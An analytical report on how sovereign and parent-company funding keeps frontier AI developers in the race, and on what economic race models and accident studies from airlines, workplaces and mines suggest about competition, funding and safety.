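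Investors who need a return might well have bought more shares at a lower price. Several of them, including Coatue, T. Rowe Price and Sequoia, joined the autumn round, according to Mint's *OpenAI raises $11 billion at $1.25 trillion valuation*. At that valuation, OpenAI could cover a year's losses by selling about 3.5% of the company. If investors thought it was worth only $400 billion, it would have to sell 11%, which existing shareholders would hate but the company would survive.

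OpenAI could also lose less money. Jin reports that it cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from Anthropic. New owners could make it raise prices again and spend less on research, but a developer that cuts research far enough eventually leaves the frontier, even while its chatbot is still doing well.

OpenAI could probably raise the money from investors who require a return, but by a much smaller margin than Anthropic. It has also put off selling shares to the public until at least 2027, so it can't yet raise money from the investors who bought so many of Anthropic's shares.

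### A verdict on each developer

Eight developers are arguably at the frontier. Five are the American developers with the most computing power: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The others are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) judges that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, matches or beats the best closed models on long coding tasks at about a sixth of the price. Good results on such tests don't always carry over to other work, so Zhipu's place is less certain than Anthropic's.

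| Developer | Evidence on capability | Main source of money | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the leaders | Customers, share sales | Self-funding, or nearly |
| OpenAI | Among the leaders | Share sales, largely to suppliers and SoftBank | Fundable by return-bound investors |
| Google | Among the five with the most compute | Alphabet's other businesses | Fundable by return-bound investors |
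| Meta | First model it considers frontier came in October 2026 | Advertising | Dependent on a parent |
| SpaceX (Grok) | Trails its American rivals | SpaceX's share sales, debt and computer rental | Dependent on a parent |
| DeepSeek | Among the strongest Chinese models | Founder, technology companies, other investors | Fundable by return-bound investors |
| Moonshot | K3 came close to the American leaders | Private investors, customers | Fundable by return-bound investors |
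| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 strong on coding | Hong Kong shareholders | Fundable by return-bound investors |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Xiaomi | Unclear | Their other businesses | Unclear |
| MiniMax | Unclear | Hong Kong shareholders | Fundable by return-bound investors |
| StepFun | Unclear | City funds, manufacturers, Tencent | Probably dependent on a state |
| Mistral | Probably more than a year behind | Industrial, private and public investors | Unclear |

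Google's Gemini is funded by a parent company but probably doesn't need one. Investors have valued two of its rivals at more than $1 trillion each, so a separate company that owned Gemini should find backers, even if it had to pay the market price for Google's chips. It would lose some of the advantage of being built into Google's search engine and phones, but it could sell the same service to Google.

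Meta's lab would have more trouble. Outside investors might not have waited for it to recover from Llama 4. They might fund it now that it has a stronger model, but as a separate company it would have to win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic without Meta's apps.

SpaceX could rent out the chips it uses for Grok. It already rents its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for about $15 billion a year. According to Matsuoka, Colossus 1 has more than 200,000 AI chips. If Grok needed as many, SpaceX would give up about the same amount in rent by keeping them for Grok. An owner who wanted only a return would need to believe that Grok could eventually earn more than the rent. Investors put $20 billion into xAI in January, so some may have believed this.

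The three Chinese developers could probably all stay. DeepSeek raised about 60 billion yuan over its two rounds from sources other than state investors and technology companies, a third of it from its founder. The other 40 billion is still about twelve times what Zhipu spent on research in 2025. Moonshot raised more than it had asked for in its last round, and its sales have reached $1 billion a year.

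Zhipu is the least certain of the three because it has had state shareholders since its early rounds and lost more than six times its revenue in 2025. But the loss was only about $700 million, or 0.6% of the company's market value in June. It could cover that by selling a small amount of stock, as long as its share price didn't collapse.

### How many would remain

The three cases below remove the money itself, which is harsher than removing only the strategic motive, because a sovereign fund or parent company that cared only about profit might still fund some of these developers. In the third case, suppliers such as Amazon and Tencent may still invest in other companies, but only for the return on their shares.

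| Money removed | Developers left, out of eight | Best guess | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign and state money | 7–8 | 8 | Zhipu |
| Transfers from parent companies | 6–8 | 6 | Meta, SpaceX |
| Both | 4–7 | 6 | Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI, Zhipu |

Sovereign and state money makes the least difference to which developers would leave, because it was mostly a small part of funding rounds that private investors also joined. Money from parent companies matters more, because the owners of Meta's laboratory and Grok can keep funding them without asking outsiders to value the models.

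In the third case, up to seven developers could leave, because they could no longer replace one strategic owner with another. If SpaceX stopped paying for Grok, the Gulf funds that invested in xAI might take over some of the cost. If those funds couldn't invest either, Grok would have to rely on investors who need a return and can see how much its chips would earn if rented out.

OpenAI would probably remain in that case, but its place would be in doubt. It would lose its Gulf funding, and Amazon and Nvidia would no longer count their own sales to OpenAI when deciding whether to invest in it. It could conceivably drop out, leaving only Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot at the frontier.

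A looser reading of the evidence on capability would add as many as five Chinese developers to the starting list: Alibaba, ByteDance, Xiaomi, MiniMax and StepFun. The first three rely on a parent's other profits, so including them would make parent companies look even more important. StepFun is the most likely of the five to leave if state money disappeared. Mistral would also be vulnerable if it lost public investors and contracts, but its departure wouldn't change the count.

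### Would private investors fill the gap?

These verdicts assume that a strong developer could replace a strategic investor with a private one. Neven and Sykes (2014), in *United States Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*, make a related point about American subsidies to Boeing. Because airlines negotiate large orders individually, if Boeing already has lower costs than Airbus, a subsidy adds to Boeing's profit but doesn't change Airbus's sales or prices. MGX's investment in Anthropic may have worked similarly, by giving better terms to a company that would have raised the money anyway.

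OpenAI's autumn round shows that private investors would replace only so much strategic money at a given valuation. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reports that the round fell well short of its original target even though SoftBank and MGX took part. The company then worked with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and the general public. It might have raised the full amount at a much lower valuation, but no one outside the talks knows how low.

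Replacing every strategic investor at once would be harder than replacing one. The money suppliers have invested in Anthropic and the money Amazon and Nvidia promised OpenAI in February total about $147 billion, nearly twice what the public paid in Anthropic's record listing.

Some of that money would return to the market indirectly. If Amazon and Meta spent less on AI developers, they would need to borrow less, and lenders would have more to lend to others. Microsoft, which still has cash left after its capital spending, could pay larger dividends, and its shareholders could use them to buy Anthropic shares. But those shareholders may prefer a safer investment than OpenAI.

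Private investors may also be counting on the strategic ones. Suppose a developer will be worth $2 trillion if it gets through two more funding rounds and nothing if it fails. If each round has a 90% chance of success, the company is worth $1.62 trillion today, before discounting for delay. If the chance falls to 70% because its rich backers have lost interest, it is worth $0.98 trillion. Removing the strategic motive would therefore reduce *V* as well as *B*, so holding everything else constant makes OpenAI look safer than it is.

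### Cheaper chips and staff for the survivors

When a developer leaves the frontier, chips, researchers and customers become available to those that stay. Suppose a year at the frontier costs $40 billion, and without strategic money investors think another year is worth $25 billion at one developer, $28 billion at a second and $36 billion at a third. At that cost, all three would leave. But once the first two stopped ordering chips, the cost might fall by 15% to $34 billion, and the third would stay. Assessing each developer separately at the original cost would therefore predict three exits instead of two.

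Matsuoka's projections suggest that hardware prices alone could double the cost of staying at the frontier of AI. He says memory makes up 40–50% of the cost of the parts in an AI chip, and that contract prices for standard memory rose by around 90% in the first quarter of 2026. A frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026. He projects that it will cost $18 billion in 2030 if memory prices return to normal from 2028, but $38 billion if the shortage lasts. Both figures assume that developers will use about 2.5 times as much computing each year as the year before.

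Two developers leaving wouldn't end a worldwide memory shortage. Much of the effect would come from other companies using existing machines, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. Meta is building a business that rents out computing power, so if it stopped training frontier models, it would already have a way to let others use its chips. It would probably also need to buy more from Anthropic, since it already uses Claude heavily.

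The gains would go mostly to developers that are already large. Matsuoka estimates that a company buying new chips in 2026 pays about 3.2 times as much to run a model as a company using older chips it has already paid for. He measures this by the cost of moving data from memory, a step that often limits how fast a model can answer. The gap should narrow to about 1.9 times in 2027 and then widen again. Researchers who left Meta could start a new developer, but they would face the higher cost and might do better to join Anthropic or Google.

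Cheaper computing would also change the financial case for Grok. If rents fell by half, SpaceX would give up half as much income by keeping chips for its own model. But it would also have less rental income to pay for its chips, and its lenders would be more nervous.

The effect could reverse in three or four years, because suppliers with fewer orders might build fewer factories and the remaining developers could face high prices again.

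### Selling to a rival

A return-bound owner may also leave early because someone makes a good offer. Suppose another year costs $10 billion and would bring a developer's investors an expected $25 billion. If they could recover only $3 billion by closing the company and selling its chips, *V* is $22 billion, which exceeds the cost, and they keep paying. If a stronger rival offers $18 billion for the whole company, *V* falls to $7 billion, which is less than the cost, and they sell even though the developer's prospects are no worse than before.

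The low end of the range is therefore more plausible than the accounts suggest. Even with willing investors, Moonshot or DeepSeek could be bought and absorbed by Tencent or Alibaba. If all money had to earn a return, the buyer would also need to expect a profit, but removing a competitor is often profitable. An owner with a strategic motive is more likely to refuse to sell. Liang Wenfeng made private investors give up their votes in DeepSeek, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to reject any offer for Meta's laboratory.

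The effect of a sale depends on the buyer. If Google hired Grok's researchers and rented its chips, there would be one fewer developer, and Google, already a leader, would gain most of what that developer had. If a company without a frontier model bought Grok and kept training it, the number of developers would stay the same, as it did when SpaceX bought xAI. Competition authorities might block one leading developer from buying another, but they are more likely to allow the sale if the smaller company can show that it would otherwise close.

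## What more competitors do to safety in models of the race

Strategic capital may be keeping about two of the eight frontier developers in the race. Whether their presence makes AI more dangerous depends largely on how the other six respond. Nobody can observe the same race without those two, so researchers have built models in which developers trade speed against safety, and worked out what changes when one more joins. In most of these models, an extra competitor adds risk. The models differ on why, and on whether a weak competitor matters much.

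### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. In it, *N* developers race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI succeeds equals the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every developer with nothing.

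A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds. If a rival's AI succeeds, the developer gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. When *e* is 0, a developer doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The range μ determines how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is large, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose *N* developers know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one of them lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, however many rivals it has. The extra danger matters to it only if it wins, which happens one time in *N*. Adding rivals therefore reduces the expected loss from cutting safety without changing the gain. Safety settles at μ/(*eN*), the level at which no developer gains by changing its own, so the risk is 1 − μ/(*eN*), or zero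 if μ exceeds *eN*. If μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two developers, 67% with three and 80% with five.

The number of developers matters differently if they all know one another's capabilities. The strongest one wins, and it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second-strongest to cut corners and overtake it. Its safety equals the gap between their capabilities divided by enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Adding a developer raises the average risk, because a more crowded field usually has a smaller gap at the top. But a developer in third place has no influence on the winner. If three developers have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and enmity is 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. It stays at 40% if the weakest leaves, but if the second-strongest leaves instead, the gap grows to 0.7 and the winner's safety rises to 100%.

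SpaceX and Meta, the developers most likely to depend on strategic money, have mostly trailed the leaders. In this version of the model, they would add no risk until one of them reached second place.

Adding developers can lower the risk, but only if each knows its own capability and not its rivals', and if capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Weak developers then take the largest risks, but they rarely win in a big field. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting, at 1, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With μ at 6, the same change lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5%. Frontier AI is probably closer to the case in which developers know one another's capabilities, since they can test rivals' released models, though not unreleased ones.

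Enmity falls if the losers share in the winner's gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. With three developers that know one another's capabilities, and μ and *e* both at 1, the risk is 75% without this promise. If the winner must give half its profits to causes that all the developers value as highly as their own profits, effective enmity halves and the risk falls to 53%. An investor with shares in three rivals, such as MGX, also loses less when one of them beats another, but this would reduce the risk only if the developers acted on the investor's wishes.

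### More firms sharing the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, whereas the developers in Armstrong's model have no budget. Speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival.

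When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. AGI arrives sooner, and catastrophe is more likely if someone reaches it. The logic resembles Armstrong's, in that a firm's own precautions matter less to it when it will probably lose.

In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but its effect on risk, given that someone reaches AGI, depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, the risk falls because firms have room to pursue safety as well as speed. Above a critical number of firms, the risk rises, and reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there.

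Competition can lead firms to race towards AGI even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that reaches it safely and nothing to its rivals, a catastrophe costs every firm $200 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. A firm without rivals wouldn't build AGI, because it would expect to gain $60 billion and lose $80 billion. But if two rivals are going ahead anyway, it faces the expected $80 billion loss whether it takes part or not. Taking part gives it a one-in-three chance of winning, which adds a third of the $60 billion expected gain, or $20 billion, so it joins the race.

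The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, suggests that this may explain why some AI company leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that firms can postpone. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms race at an expected loss, and argues that well-designed legal liability could deter them from releasing unsafe systems.

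### How much danger a month's delay must remove

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure to race. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A larger share brings the developer to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger.

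Gan measures danger by the *hazard*, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. Monthly hazards add up, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which means an 11% chance of catastrophe.

The model's main result is a condition for accepting one more month of delay. It uses six quantities, two of which, *V* and *B*, meant something else in the exit condition:

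- *N* is the number of developers, all level with one another.
- *V* is the value of a month, meaning the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the proportion of its value that a payoff loses by coming a month later.
- Π is the commercial prize for the winner.
- *B* is what each developer keeps if there is no catastrophe, whoever wins.
- κ is the advantage of a head start. At Gan's value of 0.075, leading a rival by one month improves a developer's odds against it by about 8%.

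Suppose one developer considers finishing a month earlier. It is responsible for only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the extra danger lowers its expected payoff by a proportion *V*/*N*. But getting the payoff sooner raises its value by a proportion *r*.

It also gains a better chance at the prize. From a level start, a month's lead raises its chance of winning by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*², which is worth Π times that amount. Before speeding up, it expected to receive Π/*N* + *B*. Dividing the gain by this figure gives κ(*N* − 1)Π/[*N*(Π + *NB*)]. Developers speed up until the cost of saving another month equals the two gains:

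*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/[*N*(Π + *NB*)].

Multiplying by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*).

The right-hand side is a hurdle. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month removes at least that much hazard. Gan sets *r* at 0.25% and makes the prize three times *B*, so the fraction Π/(Π + *NB*) becomes 3/(3 + *N*). The hurdles, in percent a month, are:

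- two developers: 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0
- three developers: 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6 = 8.3
- four developers: 4 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7 = 10.6

If a common rule bound every developer, nobody could win the prize at a rival's expense, and whoever set the rule would weigh the whole hazard. The hurdle would then be only *r*, or 0.25% a month.

| Developers | Hurdle, % a month | Computing spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
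|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three racing developers would use half their computing for research, then chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how risk might change with the number of developers, but not how high the risk is with three.

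The model's results depend heavily on the starting risk. If racing carries a 25% risk, three developers would accept a month's delay that removed 1.7% of the hazard, and a common rule would lower the risk to about 4%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed research share. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10% for catastrophe, which would be below the range in which the model works. Gan replies that the model assumes a full-speed race to superhuman AI, so its starting risk should be higher than an estimate that allows for slower progress.

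The figures above also rest on the assumption that a new developer adds no danger of its own. Two developers create the same total hazard as four going at the same speed, so the rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from each developer going faster. With 5% of computing reserved for safety, research can use at most 95%, and four developers already reach that ceiling, so adding a fifth changes nothing. By the same reasoning, if all eight of today's frontier developers were level, losing two would change nothing either.

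Gan also tries the opposite assumption, in which each developer carries a fixed hazard and every newcomer adds to the total. The hurdle then peaks at three developers. Gan's formula gives 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Five developers would therefore each race as hard as two would, but their cumulative hazard would be two and a half times as large. Gan finds that total risk still rises with every addition from one developer to five.

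### A fourth competitor that is a year behind

The developers in those examples are all level, but a developer that needs strategic money to survive may well be behind. The calculation below applies the model's winning odds to that case, which Gan doesn't work out. Suppose three developers are level and a fourth will finish 12 months after them. Its odds against each leader are about 0.41 to 1, because κ times 12 is 0.9 and *e*⁻⁰·⁹ is 0.41, where *e* here means the mathematical constant 2.718.

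The fourth developer therefore wins 0.41/3.41 of the time, or about 12%. Each leader's chance falls from 33% to about 29%. If the fourth developer had been level with the leaders, each leader's chance would have fallen to 25%.

So a developer a year behind takes about half as much from the leaders as an equal would. It also hardly affects their speed. If each developer's hazard is fixed, a leader's hurdle falls only from 8.3% to 8.2% a month. Most of the danger it adds comes from its own research. Even that research may be less dangerous than a leader's, since the developer could learn from the leaders' published safety work, and their more advanced AI might help protect against its mistakes.

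The result depends on κ. A developer a year behind would matter even less if the first to arrive took nearly the whole market, and more if customers switched easily to the newest model.

### Subsidies and the price of computing

Strategic owners often make computing cheaper for a developer, for example when a cloud company undercharges it for rent. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine how cheaper computing affects safety. (Mckay Jensen is not the Jensen who wrote about free cash flow.) In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone.

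In one model of the race, whether cheaper computing raises safety depends on how quickly computing improves safety (α), how quickly it improves performance (β), and how much harder an AI is to make safe as its performance rises (θ). If developers are identical, cheaper computing raises safety when θ is less than α/β and lowers it when θ is greater.

Suppose computing prices fall and a developer doubles the computing it uses for both performance and safety. Its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5, the risk of disaster falls when θ is below 1 and rises when θ is above 1. At θ = 0.5, a developer with a 20% risk of causing a disaster lowers it to about 17%. At θ = 1.5, the risk rises to about 23%, because the more powerful model's need for precautions grows faster than the developer adds them. As Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, researchers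 know far less about how safety improves with computing than about how performance does, so it is hard to say whether the extra computing would raise or lower the risk from frontier AI.

Cheaper computing for only one developer also changes how its rival behaves. If θ isn't too low, a moderate discount can make both less safe, because the favoured developer uses much of the extra computing to improve performance and its rival cuts back on safety to keep up. A very large discount can instead improve safety, because once the rival has almost no chance of winning, the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and use its nearly free computing for safety. As the price of its computing approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%.

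Relying on that last result would be risky. In the model, a better AI improves a developer's chance of winning but not the size of its prize. Real developers earn more from better models even when nobody is close behind, so one with nearly free computing might keep pushing ahead. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by computer for many sets of values instead of proving them.

Their results imply that subsidising the more careful developer doesn't always improve safety. If developers disagree about how hard safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rival. But if it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often reduces safety, because the rival responds by cutting corners. Subsidising the less careful developer can then do less harm, because the more careful one won't give up as much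 safety to compete.

This model's largest limitation for judging strategic capital is that no developer can enter or leave the race. The model can show what happens when a supplier gives Anthropic or OpenAI cheaper computing, but not when cheap computing saves a developer that would otherwise have closed.

### When two rivals can slow down together

Developers in the models so far choose once and can't react to what their rivals do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other, each advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and can rise as that firm goes further. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

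If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop, at the latest, once the hazard is as high as the rate at which further progress would raise a firm's profits if its rival stood still. For example, if another month of progress would raise profits by 2%, the limit is a hazard of 2% a month. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too. The same limit applies with more than two firms. But if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes. They certainly keep going if each has too little trust that the other would ever stop.

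Strategic capital could reduce that trust. If a developer's owner will keep funding it regardless of the expected return, rivals may conclude that the developer will never slow down and see no point in slowing down themselves. A reputation for endless funding could have this effect even if the owner would eventually stop.

A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, there is no danger as long as the leading firm's technology stays within what safety research can handle. Suppose that a firm advancing at full speed raises its own profits by 2% a month and lowers its rival's by 1%, and that safety research advances at half that speed. If both firms race at full speed, each firm's profits grow 0.5 percentage points a month faster than if both kept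 pace with safety research. If only one races, its profits grow 1 percentage point faster.

If racing creates a hazard below 0.5% a month, the firms can't keep to the slower pace for long, because both do better by racing. Between 0.5% and 1%, either outcome is possible, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Above 1%, racing doesn't make sense for a firm whatever its rival does, so both can sustain the slower pace. Secrecy makes restraint harder here too, because a firm that can hide a new model for several months can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

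In this model, patient owners have more reason for restraint if the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous months. This may be an argument for sovereign funds, but patience makes little difference in Gan's model. Even if three developers had owners who didn't mind waiting at all, the hurdle would fall only from 8.3% to 7.5% a month, because most of it comes from the contest for the prize.

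A different model, in Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), gives a reason to want more competition. Two firms can each release an AI now or test it first. Competition can make them release too early, especially if being first brings a large advantage or their technologies are similar. But when tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to go first and learn from its mistakes, so too few firms release anything. Because the model lets a firm withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, it suits faults that appear in ordinary use better than an irreversible catastrophe.

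### Mergers, public developers and help for followers

The models support different policies, partly because they leave different things out.

| Model | Mergers | Safety-first public developer | Help for followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually lower the risk | No direct result | Raises the risk if it narrows a known gap at the top |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Can lower the risk | Can lower the risk | More resources for every firm help only when firms are few |
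| Gan | Lower the risk, unless research stays at its ceiling | One careful developer achieves much less than a common rule | No direct result |
| Jensen and colleagues | No direct result | Subsidies help most if it is much more careful than its rivals | Better than helping the leader only if θ is low |

The case for mergers is weaker than it looks from the table, because it depends on who merges. In the earlier example, with capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, if the two followers combine and reach 0.8, the gap to the leader halves and the winner's safety falls from 40% to 20%, even though there is one fewer developer. Gan also assumes that each developer's computing power stays the same when the number of developers changes. If Google bought Grok and used SpaceX's chips to train Gemini faster, the merger might not provide any extra time.

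A public developer that put safety first could help by winning the race or by persuading rivals, through its own caution, to slow down. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should respond to a believable commitment to caution by slowing down too.

Gan's model is less encouraging. If one of three racing developers cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. A public developer that joined the three instead of replacing one would probably do less. At that pace it would finish 51 months after its rivals and, by the same arithmetic as before, win less than 1% of the time, so its rivals would have little reason to respond to it. A government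 would therefore need to give its developer enough resources to be both cautious and competitive.

If the aim is safety, helping followers looks like the worst use of public money. In Armstrong's model, a closer second place makes the leader cut corners when capabilities are public. The best argument for helping followers is Jensen and colleagues' finding that a developer left far behind may itself cut corners. Helping it catch up can make the race safer when better performance doesn't make safety much harder. Governments usually have other reasons for supporting a national champion, and a reduction in safety doesn't make those reasons wrong.

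Gan finds that complete openness would slow developers as much as a common rule. If every developer immediately published its findings about capability, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research created. Real releases are late and incomplete, so they offer only part of this benefit. Audits help less. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 covers safety controls but doesn't limit speed. Even if it raised the share of computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in Gan's scenario would fall only from 75% to 54%, because developers would put all their remaining computing into research.

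### Which model fits strategic capital

Strategic capital can add developers to the race and give existing ones more to spend. None of the models includes both of these effects as well as the possibility that developers run out of money.

While chips are scarce, the fixed-pool model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fits most closely. A government that pays for an additional developer's chips then takes them from the other developers, and the industry as a whole puts a larger share of its computing into speed. Once suppliers have had time to expand, Gan's version with a fixed hazard for each developer fits better, because a new competitor adds computing power and danger without reducing either at its rivals.

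In that version, a developer that lags by a year barely changes how fast the leaders move. The harm to safety from keeping Grok or Meta's models at the frontier would then depend mainly on how carefully SpaceX and Meta develop them. That would change if either company caught up with the leaders, and strategic money gives them the chance to do so.

In the models, extra money for the leaders makes them safer if the number of firms is below the critical level and more dangerous if it is above. Nobody has estimated that level for frontier AI, so we can't tell from the models whether the tens of billions that suppliers have put into Anthropic and OpenAI have made their work safer or more dangerous.

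## Whether secure funding makes developers more careful

The race models leave out the fear of running out of cash, a pressure that strategic money can remove. Nobody has measured how that fear affects safety at AI developers, but economists have measured its effect at airlines, factories, mines and nuclear plants, where accidents are common enough to count.

### Time to test, and reasons to bother

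Suppose a developer has $6 billion, spends $1 billion a month, and can't raise more until it releases its next model. If training takes four months and thorough safety testing takes another four, the developer has to release the model after two months of testing or run out of cash. Another $2 billion from a sovereign fund would let it finish the tests.

But secure funding can also protect a developer from the consequences of its own mistakes. If a careless release would drive away $3 billion of business, a developer that depends on sales has good reason to spend $1 billion to prevent it, while one whose owner will cover any loss has much less reason to. Such a developer can also ignore lenders and outside investors, because it doesn't need them to fund its next model.

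A cash investment and a promise of rescue could both keep a developer in business but have opposite effects on its caution. One reason firms take too little care, according to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), is that they can't lose more than they own. (Trout works for an AI insurance company.) A developer with $5 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. If a fund buys $20 billion of new shares, the developer has $25 billion to lose and a stronger reason to prevent the damage. An expected government bailout weakens that reason, because it limits the loss. Neither effect would be strong for a catastrophe that cost trillions, since no developer could pay for that.

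### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared profits and accidents at 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She used each airline's operating margin from the year before, so that a crash's effect on profits wouldn't be mistaken for its cause. She also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience and changes that affected the whole industry. An operating margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with an average record in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

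This estimate was only borderline significant, but the link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own past. That makes it harder to attribute the link to good managers delivering both profits and safety.

The effect seemed to come mostly from the smaller airlines. Among the largest, profits had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that regulators may have watched them more closely. Frontier developers resemble the large airlines in their access to money, but no American safety regulator inspects them as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects airlines. Her results are also weak evidence about disasters. The average airline had a fatal accident only about once in six years, so her estimates for fatal accidents are imprecise.

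Madsen found a more complicated pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Brigham Young University reports that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. Managers may be most tempted to save on safety when a small saving would decide whether they hit their target. Similarly, an AI developer with plenty of cash might still be tempted to cut safety spending a few weeks before a funding round or a share sale.

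### Debt, cash and injuries at work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) covers far more accidents. It matches official injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces in 2002–09 to the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them. When a firm's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its workers had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries that made them miss at least a day's work.

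Heavy debt can be a symptom of bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw also examined three events that changed some firms' cash for reasons outside the firms. They compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The table shows each result for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

| Event | Firms affected | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad | 8.7% lower with more cash |
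| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with large debts falling due | 11.9% higher with less cash |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil companies, at their non-oil workplaces | 8.4% lower with more cash |

The crisis result is the largest, but it is also the least reliable because injuries in the two groups were already following different trends before the crisis. The oil result comes from only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. However, the three events affected largely different firms, so the results are unlikely to all be biased in the same direction.

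Cohn and Wardlaw think workplace safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits are slow to appear and hard to prove. The same is true of much AI safety research. A developer short of cash could cancel a six-month study of its models' behavior, and no customer would notice.

Some evidence also suggests that financiers don't reliably enforce care. When a borrower breaks a condition of its loan, the lender gains power over how the firm is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became less safe after lenders gained this power, because the lenders pressed firms to cut costs. If AI lenders behave the same way, a developer that doesn't need to borrow loses little useful supervision.

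But a boom can also make companies less careful. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, where world prices change for reasons no single mine controls. Higher prices substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules, since every hour spent on precautions then cost more in lost sales. When a mine's cash flow rose without this incentive to produce more, injuries fell. Strategic money has reached AI developers during a boom, so they have had both more cash for safety and more to lose by waiting, and in the mines the second effect was stronger.

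### Nuclear plants without guaranteed prices

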